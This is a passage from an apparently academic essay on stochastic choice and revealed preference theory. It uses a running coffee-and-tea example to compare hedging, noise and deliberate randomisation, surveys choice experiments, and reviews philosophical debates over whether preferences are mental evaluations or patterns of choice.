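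Adding a third drink is more informative. Suppose the host adds a juice that is worth 27p on either assumption. When all three drinks are available, the agent ignores the juice, because the mixture of coffee and tea is worth 28p. If the host then takes away the tea, the agent can no longer hedge. Coffee alone is worth only 26p to it, and mixing coffee with juice is worth less than juice alone, so it always takes juice and coffee's share falls from 90% to zero.

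This violates regularity, since putting the tea back raises coffee's share. *Deliberately Stochastic* proves that an agent with a continuous ranking of lotteries must violate both regularity and strong stochastic transitivity somewhere, unless it mixes only to break ties. An agent that draws its rankings at random never violates regularity, so the two explanations can describe the same behaviour only when the agent has one fixed ranking and is breaking ties.

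The agent with an entropy bonus doesn't violate regularity either, but a hedging agent can, because coffee and tea are useful to it as a pair. The two accounts of wanting the mixture therefore make different predictions. But hedging can't explain every violation. If stale coffee on the tray makes someone take fresh coffee more often, hedging isn't the reason, because stale coffee would never be part of the best mixture.

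Most of the 141 people in the lottery experiment from the last section satisfied regularity, which is some evidence against hedging as the usual reason for mixing. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because people who hedge may violate regularity only when the menu includes an option like the juice, which is slightly worse than the best mixture but better than either of its parts.

An agent that hedges can also take one drink more often but prefer the other if it has to choose one for certain. Suppose coffee is worth 30p and tea 25p if the agent needs to wake up, while coffee is worth 20p and tea 115p if it needs to calm down. The best mixture is again 90% coffee, worth 29.5p on either assumption. But the cautious value of coffee for certain is 20p, and that of tea for certain is 25p, so the agent would want tea if the host could stock only one drink. It mostly takes coffee in the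 mixture because a small chance of tea is enough to protect it if it needs to calm down.

### Asking the same question three times in a row

If people are asked the same question twice in a row, a change of mood shouldn't alter their answer. But people who vary their choices on purpose should still switch, at least if they know the question is being repeated. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) based an experiment on this idea in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*.

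They gave 80 students in Los Angeles ten pairs of lotteries. In three pairs, one lottery was at least as good as the other in every respect. In three "easy" pairs, one was clearly better, and in four "hard" pairs, neither was obviously better. In one hard pair, the first lottery paid 10 or 90 tokens with equal probability, while the second paid 32, 45, 45 or 56, each with a probability of a quarter. Twenty tokens were worth a dollar.

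In one part of the experiment, students saw each pair of lotteries three times without warning, with other questions in between. In a later part, they saw seven of the pairs three times in a row and knew they would. The experimenters paid for only one of these choices, picked at random, so students couldn't build a portfolio by collecting several lotteries, but they could create a mixture. Someone who chose one lottery twice and the other once had a two-thirds chance of playing the first if the payment came from that question.

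Ninety percent of students switched at least once when the repeats were far apart. When the repeats were consecutive, 71% still did, almost always on the hard pairs. 61% switched in both parts but never on a pair with a dominated lottery. Another 23% switched only when the repeats were far apart, as one would expect of people with moods or temporary errors.

Afterwards, the experimenters asked students why they had switched on consecutive repeats, and two assistants sorted the answers. Of the 52 switchers whom both assistants classified the same way, 41 (79%) said they had done it deliberately. Six said they had changed their minds, one said the options were equally good, and nobody called it a mistake. Most of the deliberate switchers mentioned hedging, diversification or the different risks of the two lotteries.

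These reports are the most direct evidence for this view, but the students explained themselves after the fact and had no incentive to be accurate. One wrote of wanting a better chance of "more tokens with varied options", which sounds like building a portfolio, even though only one choice counted. A person can switch on purpose because they have misunderstood how the payment works.

The switching persisted in other settings. When Agranov and Ortoleva asked 26 Caltech students the hard question described above with ten times as much money at stake, half of them switched. In another version, 47 students chose between $12 now with $10 in two weeks and $3 now with $22 in two weeks, and 34% switched. When 57 students divided money among themselves and two others, 42% switched.

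The original students could also pay one token, or five cents, to let a simulated coin decide, and 29% did so at least once. An agent that follows expected utility at the moment of choice would never pay for this, even if its utility function had changed since the last question. But 4% of students paid for the coin even when one lottery dominated the other, so some of these choices probably came from confusion.

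Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their results don't rule out every version of the competing views. They assume that a random taste or a noisy judgement stays the same across consecutive repeats. If people draw a new error each time they look at the screen, noise can explain the switching too.

### Following the mouse

Adamo and Coricelli, in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, repeated the experiment with 49 students at the University of Southern California and recorded their mouse movements. The lotteries appeared in the top corners of the screen, and participants started from the bottom. Someone torn between the two tends to drift towards one before choosing the other, so the researchers measured the area between the mouse's path and a straight line to the chosen option.

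Switching was again common, with 84% of students switching when the repeats were far apart and 65% when they were consecutive. When the repeats were far apart, the paths were just as curved on later repeats as on the first. When the repeats were consecutive, the paths were much straighter after the first choice. Adamo and Coricelli take the straighter paths as a sign that students had made a plan on the first choice and were carrying it out.

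Straighter paths fit that explanation, but people may also move more directly once they know what is on the screen. Two other results make it harder to attribute both kinds of switching to the same wish to mix. Twelve students switched on pairs with a dominated lottery when the repeats were far apart, which hedging can't explain, but none did when the repeats were consecutive. On the hard pairs, switching in one part of the experiment didn't significantly predict switching in the other.

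Applicants to German universities have to submit several rankings of universities at the same time, although only one will count. Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker found that 14% of the applicants to medical schools in their data submitted inconsistent rankings. A change of taste is an unlikely explanation, because there was no delay between the rankings.

### Free randomisation

Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals*, charged a fee for choosing instead of for randomizing. They asked 175 students in China to choose between a 70% chance of ¥24 and a 25% chance of ¥80 nine times, with other questions in between. In separate questions, the students compared each of these bets with a range of alternatives, and could either let a computer choose at random for free or pay ¥0.10 to choose for themselves.

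Of the participants, 77.7% let the computer choose at least once. Anyone who valued the difference between the options at less than ¥0.10 would have done so, even without wanting a mixture. The questions also converged on each person's point of indifference, so many of the comparisons were close. The result suggests that people often lack a preference worth paying for, which is different from preferring the mixture to both options.

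On average, people let the computer choose over a range of sure payments about ¥1.35 wide for the safer bet and ¥4.74 wide for the riskier one. Exact ties are unlikely to explain ranges this wide, as with the lists of choices from Agranov and Ortoleva's *Ranges of Randomization* in the section on indifference. Either a preferential gap or a wish to hedge would produce such ranges.

Shi and colleagues also used both sets of questions to estimate how random each person's choices were. If people choose by the logit formula with a fixed taste for mixing, the nine direct choices and the free randomisation should give the same estimate. The estimates differed, and those from the free randomisation also varied with the bet. A fixed taste for mixing therefore can't account for both kinds of choice.

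### Do repeated choices match the mixture people ask for?

Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, argue that most inconsistency comes from noise. In their view, people are inconsistent mainly when the options are close in value, as Fechner found with weights. They call the difference in value "strength of preference".

Agranov and Ortoleva reported that differences in value couldn't account for the switching in their original experiment. But the average payoffs of the two lotteries differed by at most 7.25 tokens in the hard pairs and by at least 15 in the easy ones. The hard pairs were therefore also the close ones, so the experiment couldn't separate difficulty from closeness.

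In their first experiment, 103 participants in Zurich saw 37 pairs of lotteries four times each, with other questions in between. The experimenters used another 20 pairs to estimate each person's utility function. Participants chose inconsistently in 19% of cases, and did so more often when the two lotteries were closer in estimated value.

The same people then saw each of the 37 pairs again and chose one of five urns. Each urn held four balls, and each ball stood for one of the two lotteries, so people could choose a 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% chance of the first lottery. Four repeated choices can produce the same proportions. If people had been mixing on purpose, the proportions in their repeated choices should have resembled those in the urn they chose.

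People asked for a mixture in 945 cases, about a quarter of the total. The proportions in their repeated choices matched the urn exactly in only 15% of those cases. Someone who draws at random each time will often miss the target in four attempts, but the match was poor even compared with random draws. The table covers the 472 cases in which people asked for a 75% chance of the lottery with the higher average payoff.

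| Times they took that lottery in four choices | Share of cases | Expected from independent draws at 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 71% | 32% |
| 3 | 16% | 42% |
| 2 | 8% | 21% |
| 1 or 0 | 5% | 5% |

Most people who said they wanted a mixture of this kind had taken the better lottery every time. Conversely, in 352 of the 716 cases where someone's four choices differed, the person asked for no mixing when they chose an urn. If the urn choices show what people wanted, a wish to mix can't explain about half of the inconsistency.

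In the second experiment, 225 people online could choose either lottery or a free coin toss. Halving all the payoffs brought the options closer together in value and raised the use of the coin from 4.7% to 5.5% of choices, a small but statistically clear effect.

The third experiment, with 221 people, varied the price of the coin. They used it 12% of the time when it was free and about 4.5% of the time when it cost between 10p and 50p, and 165 of them never paid for it. When there was no coin, the same people gave inconsistent answers for 32% of the pairs. If they were randomizing in their heads, they had no need to buy a coin, so the low demand at a positive price isn't strong evidence against this view. The low demand for the free coin is stronger evidence, although a 50/50 coin toss is a poor substitute for a 90/10 mixture.

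### Where each explanation has trouble

An agent with an entropy bonus follows the logit formula, so it also mixes more when the options are closer in value. More inconsistency near indifference therefore doesn't by itself favour the noise explanation. The urn experiments are stronger evidence against the view that the agent wants the mixture, because they compare what people do with the mixture they ask for.

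The cautious-agent model has more difficulty explaining the effect of halving the payoffs. Halving every value in the table of drinks leaves the best mixture at 90/10, so the model gives no reason for the agent to mix more. It better explains why people choose dominated lotteries less often than the basic Fechner model predicts. The two lotteries in the Zurich experiment's dominated pair were close in value, but only 4 of the 103 participants chose inconsistently between them. Hedging easily explains this, because a dominated lottery is never part of the best mixture. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that changes in people's attitude to risk would also explain it, since people would prefer the better lottery whatever their attitude.

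Noise alone also doesn't explain why someone would pay for a coin flip. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues suggest that people may hand over a decision because they are struggling with it, and may not know their real reasons when asked. They accept that when people are told a question will be repeated several times in a row and they change their answers, this is convincing evidence that they want to randomise. But they add that announcing the repeats may make participants think the experimenters expect varied answers.

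Agranov, Healy and Nielsen tested the same people in games and in individual choices to see whether mixing is a stable trait. They found that it is, but people whose judgements are noisy in one setting may well be noisy in another. They counted people as mixers if they chose their usual option less than 90% of the time, so the agent who chooses coffee exactly 90% of the time would narrowly fail to qualify.

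The experiments suggest that whether people want the mixture depends partly on how the host makes the offers. If the host announces 100 identical offers and makes them one after another, people may well vary their choices on purpose. If the offers come on separate mornings and nobody mentions a gamble, noise is a better first guess for why a human agent's choices vary.

### Offering the agent the mixture itself

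The host can also test this agent directly, using a lidded cup that contains coffee with probability 0.9 and tea otherwise. If the host puts the cup on the tray with open coffee and open tea, the result may be hard to interpret, because an agent that can draw its own slips doesn't need the cup. The host should therefore offer only open coffee and the lidded cup.

The cautious agent in the table will take the lidded cup every time, and would pay up to 2p extra for it. An agent whose tastes change will take the open coffee on the 90 mornings when it wants coffee, and the lidded cup only on the other 10. An agent that prefers coffee but sometimes slips will mostly take the open coffee. An indifferent agent may take either, but will stop taking the lidded cup if it costs a penny more.

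The test works less well for an agent that gets a bonus from spreading its own choices. If such an agent treats the lidded cup as one more option, worth the average of its contents, then with the logit values above it will take the lidded cup about 45% of the time. So will an agent with the same values and double exponential errors.

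## The objection that a choice must come from an evaluation

So far we have taken for granted that the agent compares coffee with tea. But something that makes no such comparison can produce the same numbers. Each of these ends up with 90 coffees and 10 teas:

- A vending machine has a single button, marked "hot drink". It should always pour from the coffee canister, but a faulty switch makes it pour from the tea canister one time in ten.
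- A person reading a newspaper takes whichever cup is nearer. The coffee is nearer on 90 mornings and the tea on 10.
- A person rolls a die weighted to land on "coffee" 90% of the time, and drinks whatever comes up.
- A person likes coffee better and always reaches for it, but picks up the wrong cup one time in ten.

Only the last person gets more coffee because they like it better. The machine doesn't like anything. The newspaper reader and the die-roller may well prefer one of the drinks, but they would end up with the same cups if they preferred the other. (Language models that favour whichever option comes first in a list resemble the newspaper reader.)

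The objection is that a frequency is evidence of a ranking only if the agent's comparison of the options helped produce the choices, because an observation supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely when the first is true. The newspaper reader would take 90 coffees whichever drink they preferred, so the 90 coffees aren't evidence of either preference. The same would be true of 900,000 coffees in a million offers.

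The host can learn which drink the guest prefers from the split without being certain that the guest compares the drinks. Suppose the host knows that the guest prefers one drink but has no idea which, and thinks there is an 80% chance that the guest compares them. Suppose also that a guest who compares them would never take the less preferred drink 90 times in 100, and that a 90/10 split in favor of coffee is as likely from a guest who compares the drinks and prefers coffee as from one who doesn't compare them. After seeing that split, the host should be about 83% confident that the guest prefers coffee. If the host had thought there was only a 50% chance that the guest compares the drinks, that confidence should be about 67%. If the host knows that the guest is reading the newspaper and not comparing the drinks, it should stay at 50%.

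### Preference as an evaluation

The objection assumes that a preference is something separate from the choices it leads to. Hausman (2023) defends that assumption in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, whose title is his definition of a preference. On this definition, a preference is an evaluation in the thin sense of a ranking that influences choice, and it may rest on a whim. It is comparative because, unlike a wish, it sets one option against another. It is subjective because it ranks the options as the agent understands them. It is total because it covers everything the agent finds relevant. For example, a guest might enjoy tea more but still prefer coffee overall because the host went to some trouble to make it.

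One of Hausman's arguments against equating preference with choice is that beliefs also affect what people choose. In an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala, Vincent eats at Pizza Bella Napoli because he likes it better than Pizza Vesuvio. Tony has the opposite preference but makes the same choice because he wrongly thinks Pizza Vesuvio is closed.

People also have preferences about things they can't choose, such as who wins an election, and these preferences help explain how they vote. If preferring coffee were just choosing it, "because I prefer it" would not explain why anyone chose coffee.

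The economist Amartya Sen criticised revealed preference in his 1977 essay *Rational Fools* for using a single ranking to describe both what people choose and what is good for them. People sometimes act out of commitment to a principle, even when it makes them worse off. A guest might enjoy tea more but choose coffee on 90 mornings in 100 to leave the tea for others. An economist who defines preference as choice, and then treats preference as a measure of welfare, would wrongly conclude that coffee is better for this guest.

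Hausman agrees that choice and preference are different, but would say that this guest prefers taking the coffee, because a total evaluation includes the commitment. Hausman also rejects the idea that a preference is a judgement about one's own welfare. Someone can prefer that one party wins the Senate while knowing that the result won't affect them.

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, call the view that preferences are real mental states "mentalism", and compare preferences to electrons, which scientists can't observe directly but treat as real. In another paper, Dietrich and List mention a person who, out of politeness, always takes the second-largest slice of cake. Offered a medium and a small slice, the person takes the small one, but if the host adds a large slice, the person takes the medium one. These choices violate the weak axiom, so no ranking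 of slices by size can produce them, but a liking for cake combined with good manners may explain them.

Hausman's account doesn't settle the 90/10 case on its own. One of its axioms is that an agent chooses the option it prefers to all others if it knows that option is available. If this axiom held without exception, the ten teas would rule out a constant preference for coffee unless the agent mistook the tea for coffee. This is close to the view that any mixing shows the absence of a strict preference. But Hausman regards the axioms as idealisations that hold only approximately, so an agent that prefers coffee could still sometimes choose tea by mistake. The account doesn't specify how often this can happen before we should stop attributing the preference to the agent.

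### The case for leaving the mind out

Defenders of a behavioural definition accept that people have minds. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, describes drinking coffee one morning and tea the next. Thoma prefers the taste of coffee but wanted to stay calm for an important meeting on the second day. A flatmate watching this can rule out indifference, because Thoma would have made the same choices even if the chosen drink had been slightly harder to find. To fit both choices into one consistent ranking, the flatmate has to describe the options in more detail, such as "coffee on an ordinary day" and "tea before an important meeting".

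Thoma doubts that people have attitudes to options as detailed as these. They like the taste of coffee and want to be calm, and on an ordinary morning the taste is enough to explain the choice, without any thought of meetings. The detailed ranking is then best understood as a summary of what the person chooses or would choose. Such a summary also applies more widely because it leaves the causes of choice open. An economist can use the same theory whether people choose out of habit, on impulse, from a sense of duty or after long deliberation, and researchers have also applied it to rats and pigeons.

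*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) accepts that economists must describe the options as the agent believes them to be. On this approach, Tony was never choosing between two open restaurants, so he didn't reveal a preference for Pizza Bella Napoli. Hausman replies that Tony and Vincent then made different choices, and that an observer can't tell from their behaviour what either of them chose.

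Some defenders of revealed preference don't use preferences to explain choices. The economist Ken Binmore, for example, calls it the "Causal Utility Fallacy" to say that someone chose an option because it had more utility for them. Vredenburgh, by contrast, argues in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (2019) that we can explain a choice by showing how it fits into a wider pattern. *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences* (2023) goes further and argues that a disposition to choose can be a cause.

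Vredenburgh's example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Agents from two groups of about equal size live on a grid, and each moves if the share of neighbours from its own group falls below a threshold. The groups stay mixed when the threshold is under a third and separate when it is over a third. The threshold helps to explain the outcome if a different threshold would have changed it. It makes no difference whether the agents move out of fear, dislike or a desire for company. Vredenburgh thinks behavioural explanations work best when many different motives could lead to the same behaviour, when we can't separate the agent's contribution from that of its surroundings, or when the surroundings leave the agent little freedom.

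Clarke (2020), in *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics*, doubts that a sharp line divides the two sides. Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, meaning its causes and effects. Clarke argues that their claims about preferences reduce to claims about which inputs lead to which choices, unless they restrict what counts as a cognitive variable in ways they won't like. Guala's view, which lies between the two sides, treats a preference as a disposition that depends on beliefs and can have different causes in different agents. On this view, committees, animals and robots could have preferences too. Hausman accepts this, adding that the mentalist account is only about humans.

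### How far a behavioural definition can answer the objection

Most defenders of the view that a preference is a pattern in choices also count the choices an agent would make in other circumstances. If only actual choices counted, the vending machine and the coffee lover would have the same preference. *Conditional revealed preference* similarly argues that a claim about someone's values should predict what they would do with different information or different expectations of other people.

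Changing the setup separates the four cases. If the host swaps the canisters in the machine, it will pour 90 teas. The newspaper reader will take 90 teas if the host swaps the positions of the cups, and the die-roller will do the same if the host swaps the labels on the die. None of these changes would affect the coffee lover, who goes for the coffee wherever it is. A behaviourist can therefore agree that the original 100 cups weren't enough, and ask for more behaviour instead of evidence about the agent's internal processes.

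The behavioural definition has a different problem with this agent. In one of Thoma's versions, an agent prefers coffee to tea if it does or would choose coffee when those are the only options. In another, it prefers coffee if it would never choose tea when coffee is available. Vredenburgh requires a rule that results in the same choice whenever the context is the same. None of these definitions covers an agent that sometimes takes each drink in the same context. Someone has to add that "chooses" means "always chooses" or "usually chooses", and the agent's behaviour can't settle which of these to use. (One proposal for AI agents that accept shutdown uses the stricter reading, so that any random choice counts as a lack of preference.)

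Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, argues against recent defences of the behavioural view, the claim that preferences are patterns of choice. Beck distinguishes this claim from two other things called revealed preference theory: a research programme that developed methods for working out utilities from choices, and the claim that economists should use no evidence except choices. An economist can reject the behavioural view and still use the methods.

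Beck uses a case of interference to argue that by a preference, economists mean what lies behind a choice rather than the choice itself. Suppose an agent takes coffee over tea. It also takes a ticket that pays out a coffee if a coin lands heads over a similar ticket for tea. Economists would say that its preference for coffee explains its choice of ticket. Now suppose someone pushes the agent's hand so that it picks up the tea. If the preference were just the choice, the agent would now prefer tea and should want the tea ticket. But whatever led it to reach for the coffee hasn't changed, so it will still take the coffee ticket. To change both choices, we would have to change what lies behind them. Beck compares this kind of interference to a scene in the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup* in which a lemonade seller repeatedly reaches for his hat and ends up with someone else's. In the 90/10 case,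 the agent similarly reaches for coffee and ends up with tea on ten mornings in 100.

A defender can reply that the push didn't affect what the agent would choose if left alone. Beck answers a similar reply by asking how the behavioural view then differs from functionalism. Beck also argues that Thoma relies on motives under another name. Thoma includes a feature in an option's description whenever the choice depends on whether the agent believes the feature is present, and Beck points out that the agent's motives respond to exactly these features.

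Beck seems right about actual choices, and the example of the push shows why. But once a behaviourist also considers everything the agent would do in other circumstances, the two sides have little left to disagree about that matters for the coffee case. Both need to know what would happen if the cups, the labels or the agent's opinion of the drinks were different.

### Picking and choosing

Even agents that have rankings don't use them for every decision. In 1977, the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing. *Don't Be an Ass* (Champagne 2015) explains that an agent chooses when it prefers one of the options, and picks when it likes them equally but has to take one. The two philosophers' standard example of picking is taking a can of soup from a supermarket shelf of identical cans. The problem of deciding between equal options is much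 older. The Persian philosopher al-Ghazali imagined a man who wanted two equally tempting dates, and later European writers imagined a hungry donkey, Buridan's ass, between two equal bales of hay.

Something still has to determine which can the shopper takes. The social theorist Jon Elster suggested that it might be how noticeable the can is, or some other feature unrelated to its value. Champagne objects that this turns picking back into choosing, and prefers to accept that people have a separate ability to pick. But a label can catch the shopper's eye without making the soup seem any better, so noticeability can cause a pick without being a reason for it. If Elster is right, picks may well have a stable frequency. A shopper who always takes the best-lit can will take one from the left of the shelf 90% of the time if the light falls there 90% of the time. If Champagne is right, we have no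 reason to expect an even split either. On both accounts, how often the shopper picks each can doesn't show how they rank the cans.

Even when people pick, their evaluations affect what they do. The shopper takes soup rather than bleach because they want soup, and the newspaper reader presumably wouldn't take a cup of dishwater if they noticed what it was. So for the split to be evidence about coffee and tea, the choices have to depend on the agent's comparison of those two drinks, not just on some evaluation.

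The die-roller might be doing one of several things. If they like the drinks equally, rolling a die is a way of picking one. If they weighted the die themselves because they wanted a 90% chance of coffee, they chose the odds and left each drink to chance. And if they found the die in a drawer and roll it out of superstition, its weighting shows nothing about their taste in drinks.

### Does the evaluation have to cause the choice?

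The simplest way to connect evaluation and choice is to require that the agent's evaluation of the drinks cause its choices. This requirement correctly excludes the vending machine, which has no evaluation, and the newspaper reader, whose evaluation has no effect. It also correctly includes the die-roller only if their evaluation determined how they weighted the die, and it includes the coffee lover, who chose coffee 90 times because they like it better.

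In a way, the ten choices of tea also come from an evaluation. If the coffee lover hadn't reached for the coffee, they wouldn't have picked up the tea by accident. Their preference for coffee therefore helped cause choices that go against it.

A preference can even cause most of the choices by accident. Suppose a guest loves tea, and wanting it makes them so nervous that they fumble and grab the coffee 90 times in 100. Their evaluation of the drinks caused all 90 of those choices, but an observer who knew only that would conclude that they preferred coffee. The philosopher Donald Davidson gave a well-known example like this in 1973. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on the rope, and the thought of letting go unnerves the climber so much that they lose their hold. The want causes the fall, but the climber doesn't let go on purpose. One could add that the evaluation must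 cause the choice "in the right way", but then we need to know which ways are right.

### Would the choices change if the evaluation changed?

Another test is to ask what would happen if the agent ranked the drinks differently. If the newspaper reader or the superstitious die-roller started to prefer the other drink, they would still get 90 coffees. If the coffee lover started to prefer tea, they would get about 90 teas. The ten slips aren't a problem, because this test applies to the whole split, not to each cup.

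The nervous guest also passes the test as it stands. If they came to love coffee, and this made them equally nervous, they would start grabbing the tea. So the test must also require that the agent becomes more likely to take a drink when it ranks that drink higher. The host can check this by adding a biscuit to the tea. This should never make a coffee lover who sometimes slips take tea less often, but it might well have that effect on the nervous guest, who would want the tea even more.

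Sometimes an evaluation produces the choices even though changing it would make no difference. Suppose a guest takes coffee because they like it, and a companion who wants the guest to drink coffee will switch the cups if the guest starts to prefer tea. The companion never has to act, so the guest's own preference produces the choices, but the guest would have drunk the same thing without it.

The test is right about what the split shows, even though this case looks like an objection to it. A host who knows about the companion, but not whether the companion has ever switched the cups, would expect 90 coffees whichever drink the guest preferred. The split therefore gives this host no reason to think the guest prefers coffee, even though that preference did cause the choices. To learn more, the host would have to find out whether the companion ever switched the cups.

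The host must also make a change that distinguishes between possible explanations of the guest's choices. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses someone who prefers the taste of coffee to that of peppermint tea, where coffee always comes in red cups and tea in blue ones. Taste and colour then explain the choices equally well. If the host swaps the cup colours and coffee's share falls from 90% to 10%, the guest was choosing by colour.

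### Does the evaluation have to explain the frequency?

An evaluation can explain some of the choices without explaining why one drink is chosen more often. Suppose that on 80 mornings out of 100, a guest reading the newspaper takes the nearer cup, which is coffee 70 times and tea 10 times. On the other 20 mornings, they look at the tray and take coffee because they prefer it. The total is 90 coffees and 10 teas, but coffee would be ahead even without those 20 mornings.

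On those 20 mornings, the preference causes the choice, since the guest would have taken tea if they had preferred it. But a guest who preferred tea would still have taken 70 coffees and 30 teas. The guest took more coffee than tea because of where the host put the cups, and the preference explains only why they took 90 coffees instead of 70. If the host had put each drink nearer equally often, as with the half-asleep agent earlier, the preference would have determined which drink the guest took more often.

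The coffee lover's preference only has to explain why they get more coffee than tea. They get 90 coffees rather than 99 because of how clumsy they are.

The evaluation also doesn't have to explain each cup. If someone weights a die to get the mixture they want, their evaluation explains the 90% exactly, but only the roll explains why they had tea on a particular Tuesday. Their split is good evidence of which mixture they like but, as with the cautious agent in the previous section, it may be poor evidence of which drink they would take if they had to choose one for certain.

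An observer can therefore learn from the split which drink the agent prefers only if ranking a drink higher makes the agent more likely to choose it, and this effect is large enough to determine which drink the agent chooses more often. The observer doesn't need to know exactly how the evaluation leads to the choice, which is the part of the behaviourists' argument that is correct.

### An agent that is still finding out what it prefers

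An agent's values can also influence its choices more or less strongly. In *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2021) study an agent with fixed values that it doesn't fully know and can learn about only by spending time on the decision. In their example, someone chooses one of four QR codes, each made of 441 small squares, and receives a euro for every black square in it. The codes have 229, 232, 242 and 248 black squares.

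With no time to look, the person may be drawn to whichever code stands out. Their choices may have stable frequencies, but these don't show what they value, even though they certainly prefer more money. With unlimited time, they count the black squares and always take the code with 248. An observer can then tell which code is best but not by how much, because the person would be just as consistent if the other codes had 247 or none.

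With limited time, they might check four random squares in each code and take the one that looks blackest. Given only the best and worst codes, this method would find the better one about 55% of the time. To be right 90% of the time, they would have to check roughly half the squares in each code. As with Fechner's weights, the frequency of mistakes now indicates how large the difference is.

Something similar could be true of the drinks. The agent knows which cup holds the tea, but it may need a moment to work out how much it would enjoy it. For a choice between two drinks, the model gives the probability of taking coffee after t seconds as

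P(coffee, {coffee, tea}) = 1 / (1 + e^−[(u(coffee) − u(tea))/λ(t) + b]).

Here b is the agent's initial bias towards coffee, and λ(t) is the amount of noise, which falls from infinity towards zero as the agent gets more time. At the start, there is so much noise that the values have no effect and the choice depends only on the bias. As the noise disappears, the agent becomes certain to take the drink with the higher value.

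The meaning of a 90/10 split therefore depends on how long the agent had to think. If it had no time, the split shows only a bias of 2.20 towards coffee. If it had unlimited time and still mixes, the drinks must be exactly tied in value, and the split shows only how the agent breaks the tie. If it had some time but not unlimited time, the split combines the bias with the difference in value, as in the earlier example of errors that favour one drink.

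Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues separate the two by comparing choices before and after the agent has had time to think. On their definition, the agent reveals a preference for coffee if thinking makes it more likely to take coffee. Suppose the agent takes coffee 95% of the time when it has to answer at once, and 90% of the time when it has ten seconds. Thinking has made it less likely to take coffee, so it prefers tea, even though it still usually takes coffee. With enough time to cut the noise to a quarter of its ten-second level, it would take coffee about 49% of the time, and with unlimited time it would always take tea.

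If the share of coffee instead rises from 50% to 90%, the agent prefers coffee, and the log odds rise by 2.20. If its share of tea over water rises from 50% to 75% in the same time, the log odds rise by 1.10, so the agent's preference for coffee over tea is twice as strong as its preference for tea over water. An agent that knew its own values perfectly would always choose coffee over tea and tea over water, so its choices wouldn't reveal that one preference was stronger than the other.

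For these comparisons to make sense, the order of the gaps must not depend on the deadline. If five seconds of thinking moves the agent's choices more for coffee against tea than for tea against water, ten seconds must too. An observer can check this from the choices. This requirement, together with Luce's axiom at every deadline and some technical conditions, characterises the model.

The newspaper reader may strongly prefer one drink but never look up, so an observer could misread their choices. Their share of coffee stays at 90% however long they have to choose, which in the model normally means that the drinks are tied. To test whether the reader is looking, the host could replace the tea with a cup of dishwater. If the reader takes it on the ten mornings when it is nearer, their share of coffee is constant because they aren't looking, and the host still doesn't know which drink they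 prefer.

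## Recovering a ranking without knowing the source of the randomness

The host can swap cups, add biscuits or serve dishwater to find out why the agent sometimes takes tea. An economist who has only a record of past choices can't run these tests, but may still want to know how someone ranks the options. Several methods aim to recover a ranking without first determining whether the variation comes from slips, moods or a wish to mix. They all make some assumptions, but they assume less about the randomness than the models in earlier sections do.

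### Ignoring the rare choices

One approach is to ignore choices that are rare enough. The threshold rule from the section on indifference does this, and in the 90/10 case it drops tea once λ exceeds 1/9. The mathematician Peter Fishburn proposed the rule in 1978. Ok and Tserenjigmid revived it in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, where they check every value of λ instead of picking one.

With only two drinks, each value of λ gives choices that some ranking fits. Adding a third drink lets us test the choices against the weak axiom. Suppose the agent follows Luce's rule with the earlier weights of 36 for coffee, 4 for tea and 1 for water. The table shows which drinks are choosable from each menu.

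| λ | Coffee, tea | Tea, water | Coffee, water | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1/36 | both | both | both | all three |
| above 1/36, up to 1/9 | both | both | coffee | coffee and tea |
| above 1/9, up to 1/4 | coffee | both | coffee | coffee |
| above 1/4 | coffee | tea | coffee | coffee |

Three of the rows satisfy the weak axiom: the top row, with all three drinks tied; the third, with coffee above a tie between tea and water; and the bottom, with coffee above tea and tea above water. The second row violates it because the agent is willing to take tea but not water from the full menu. The agent is willing to take water when tea is available, so if it is willing to take tea from the full menu, it should be willing to take water too.

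Ok and Tserenjigmid accept rankings with gaps, so they don't count that as a failure. Coffee can rank above water while tea is unranked against both, and this explains every entry in the second row. They show that an agent following Luce's rule passes their test at every λ. But this agent has a single scale of values with no gaps, and the gap appears only because the cutoff hides the smaller differences, much as Luce's coffee drinker missed small differences in sugar. An observer who finds a gap this way shouldn't conclude that the agent has trouble comparing tea with anything.

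As the cutoff rises, the choices don't always become steadily more consistent or steadily less consistent. In an example from *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, put here in terms of drinks, an agent chooses coffee over tea 80% of the time, tea over juice two-thirds of the time, and juice over coffee two-thirds of the time. When all three are available, it chooses coffee 6/13 of the time, juice 6/13 of the time, and tea 1/13 of the time.

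- If λ is 1/10, all three drinks are tied.
- If λ is 1/5, no ranking fits, because tea is choosable against either of the other drinks alone but not against both together.
- If λ is 1/3, coffee ranks above tea, and juice is unranked against both.
- If λ is 2/3, the choices run in a loop.

Rankings exist for 5/12 of the possible values of λ, and Ok and Tserenjigmid use this fraction as a score for how consistent the agent is. The score is a poor guide to how much an observer has learned about preferences. An agent that picks completely at random gets the highest possible score, because its choices fit a ranking in which everything is tied. For the same reason, as an agent's attention lapses more often, its score first falls and then, past a certain point, rises.

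The rule also assumes that the agent chooses better drinks more often. Suppose the agent preferred tea but was half asleep on 90 mornings and took the coffee because it was nearer. It would still count as preferring coffee at every λ above 1/9, because the rule doesn't account for why choices vary and so can't correct for a cause that favours one drink.

### How long the agent takes

Choice probabilities alone reveal nothing about preferences if the noise can have any shape. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, start from this result, which specialists already knew. In their model, the agent feels some pull towards coffee or tea on each occasion,

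V = u(coffee) − u(tea) + noise,

and takes coffee if V is positive and tea if it is negative. The noise averages zero, so the agent prefers coffee if V is positive on average. A 90/10 split shows only that V is positive nine times in ten. The agent might feel a faint pull towards coffee on 90 mornings and an overwhelming pull towards tea on the other ten, in which case the average could favour tea.

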